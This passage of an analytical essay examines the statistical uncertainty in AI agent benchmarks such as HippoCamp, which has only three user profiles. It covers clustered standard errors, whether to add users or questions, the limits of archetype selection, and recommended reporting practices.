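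Other evidence suggests that the materials surrounding a task can affect the pass rate even when the task stays the same. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), two experts separately chose the company materials for eight tasks. Switching from one expert's materials to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average. Some rates rose and others fell, so the overall averages were similar (9.1 and 8.2 points higher than with the full company environment). An average over many environments can therefore hide differences that matter to someone who uses only one.

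### The lead over the GPT-5.2 agent

Comparing two systems on the same users removes some of the uncertainty, because a user who is hard for one system is often hard for the other. ChatGPT Agent Mode led the GPT-5.2 agent on all three users, by an average of 14.6 points. The three leads have a standard deviation of 15.1 points, about half that of the scores themselves. The interval for the average lead over a wider population is:

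14.6 ± 4.30 × 15.1 / √3 = 14.6 ± 37.6 points

It runs from −23 to 52 points, so it still includes zero.

ChatGPT Agent Mode led on all three users, which is weak evidence in its favour. If two systems were equally likely to win on any user, one of them would win on all three a quarter of the time. It would take six users with the same winner to bring that chance below 5%.

The lead on Bei is also only three questions out of 215, and another set of questions about her could easily reverse it. A fifth of the factual questions are about Adam, but they account for 32 of the 58 extra correct answers. Without them, the lead by question would fall from 11.1 points to 6.2.

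Miller recommends comparing systems question by question, then applying the clustered formula to the differences. This would estimate one system's lead on these three users more precisely than comparing total scores does, but it couldn't show whether the lead would hold for other people.

### More users or more questions?

The standard error of an average over users depends on variation both between users and between questions:

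SE = √(variance between users / *k* + variance between questions / (*k* × *m*))

Adding users reduces both parts, while adding questions reduces only the second. The table applies the formula to ChatGPT Agent Mode's factual scores, assuming that other users would vary as much as Bei, Adam and Victoria do.

| Users | Questions per user | Total questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 174 | 522 | ± 74 points |
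| 3 | 1,740 | 5,220 | ± 74 points |
| 6 | 87 | 522 | ± 31 points |
| 12 | 43 | 516 | ± 19 points |
| 30 | 17 | 510 | ± 12 points |

Asking ten times as many questions about the same users would narrow the interval by less than half a point, while spreading the original number of questions over 12 users would cut its width by about three-quarters. These widths are approximate because the true variation between users could be half the estimate from these three scores, or much larger. Adding users would still help more than adding questions unless users hardly differed.

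Comparing systems takes fewer users than measuring one system's accuracy. If the lead over the GPT-5.2 agent kept the same average and variation, seven users would be enough for the interval to exclude zero. Evaluators would need about 11 users to have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that size.

Repeating the same questions is no substitute for testing on new users. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows the equivalent mistake in a simulation of 20 tasks, each attempted 100 times. If an evaluator treats the 2,000 attempts as independent, the average is correct but the standard error is much too small, because there are still only 20 tasks. Repeated runs of HippoCamp would still show how consistently an agent answers questions about Bei. That would be useful because Yang and colleagues treat their results as single estimates and warn that hosted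 agents vary from run to run.

Adding new users takes a lot of time, though. Each of the more than 100 interviews took 60 to 90 minutes, so the team spent at least 100 hours on interviews alone. Preparing and checking the files took more time. Adding a question also takes considerable effort, since the released records contain about 79 annotations per question.

Survey researchers face the same choice when they decide how many people to interview in each town. Their standard formula for the most efficient number of questions per user is:

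*m* = √((cost of a user / cost of a question) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a user costs as much as 100 questions and ρ is 0.3, the best number of questions per user is about 15. For the cost of three users with 174 questions each, evaluators could have seven users with 15 questions each, which would shrink the interval from ± 74 to about ± 29 points. If a user costs as much as 1,000 questions, the best number is 48, but cutting from 174 to 48 would not save enough to add a fourth user.

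Yang and colleagues don't publish these costs, so it is hard to say how far HippoCamp is from the most efficient design. Its 174 factual questions per user would be optimal only if adding a user cost about 13,000 times as much as adding a question, which seems unlikely.

Evaluators may want more than an efficient estimate of an average. With 174 questions per user, they can compare how a system handles documents, video and long searches within one person's files; fifteen questions would be too few for that. *MyPCBench* goes furthest in this direction by using a single user. Its tasks can show a lot about how agents handle that person's computer, but evaluators can't use them to estimate how much scores vary between people.

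APEX-Agents has 33 project worlds with about 15 tasks in each, which is much closer to the best design under the formula. Generated users like those in MemArena are even easier to produce, but MemArena's 50 people share one world and one style, so they may count as far fewer than 50 independent people.

### Chosen users are not a random sample

The interval of ± 74 points may not apply here, because its formula is for random samples. HippoCamp describes Bei, Adam and Victoria as archetypes, chosen to represent different kinds of personal computing rather than drawn at random from computer users.

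This objection is fair if the claim is only about these three users. The users are then fixed, and the remaining uncertainty comes from which questions the annotators happened to ask. On that basis, ChatGPT Agent Mode's plain mean is 62.8% ± 3.5 points, and its lead over the GPT-5.2 agent is 14.6 ± 5.6 points. Both intervals are a little too narrow, because several questions may rely on the same trip or company filing. Even so, they support the conclusion that ChatGPT Agent Mode did better on these profiles, whatever the reason.

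The profiles also show that one system can perform very differently for different people. It scored 31.2% on Bei and 90.3% on Adam, a gap far too large for the choice of questions to explain. A developer could reasonably conclude that a high average doesn't guarantee good results for every user.

Choosing archetypes doesn't justify a claim about people in general. It doesn't justify claims about students or lawyers either, because the benchmark has only one of each. Bei differs from Adam in occupation, file types, number of acquaintances and the questions annotators wrote for her, and any of these could explain the gap between their scores.

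Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that personal files are easier to use when they are well structured and involve fewer easily confused people. They write that the order of the three users "holds across method families". Adam has the highest factual accuracy for all nine systems, but the rest of the order is less consistent, with Victoria rather than Bei lowest for four of them. Their difficulty score doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, because the averages for factual questions are similar (53.8 for Bei, 51.7 for Adam and 55.0 for Victoria).

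Even with nine systems tested, the sample is still three users. Testing the explanation would require several students with tidy files and several lawyers with messy ones.

The selection rules also limit the conclusions. The team left out people whose records had gaps, whose habits were irregular or whose employers controlled their folders. These rules helped annotators write questions with verifiable answers, but they probably also excluded many people who would be harder for an assistant to help. Adding ten more profiles under the same rules would make the average more precise without making it apply to those people.

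### What to report

Miller suggests printing the number of clusters beside the number of questions. Readers would then see that HippoCamp's 521 factual questions concern three users. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether agents break EU law, reports both ordinary and clustered intervals for its 600 requests, which are variations on 60 originals. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered errors, so this takes little extra work.

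Size alone doesn't make a benchmark good at ranking models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes this point after separating differences between models from differences caused by tasks and by the software around each model. A report on a benchmark with a few isolated profiles should therefore give:

- the number of profiles, how the team chose them, and the number of questions about each, divided by task type;
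- each system's score on every profile, before any averaging;
- whether the headline average gives equal weight to users, questions or task types;
- one interval for these particular users and, if the report makes claims about other people, a separate interval that treats users as the sample;
- differences between systems on each profile, with question-level results so that others can check them;
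- the number of runs per question and how much the results varied.
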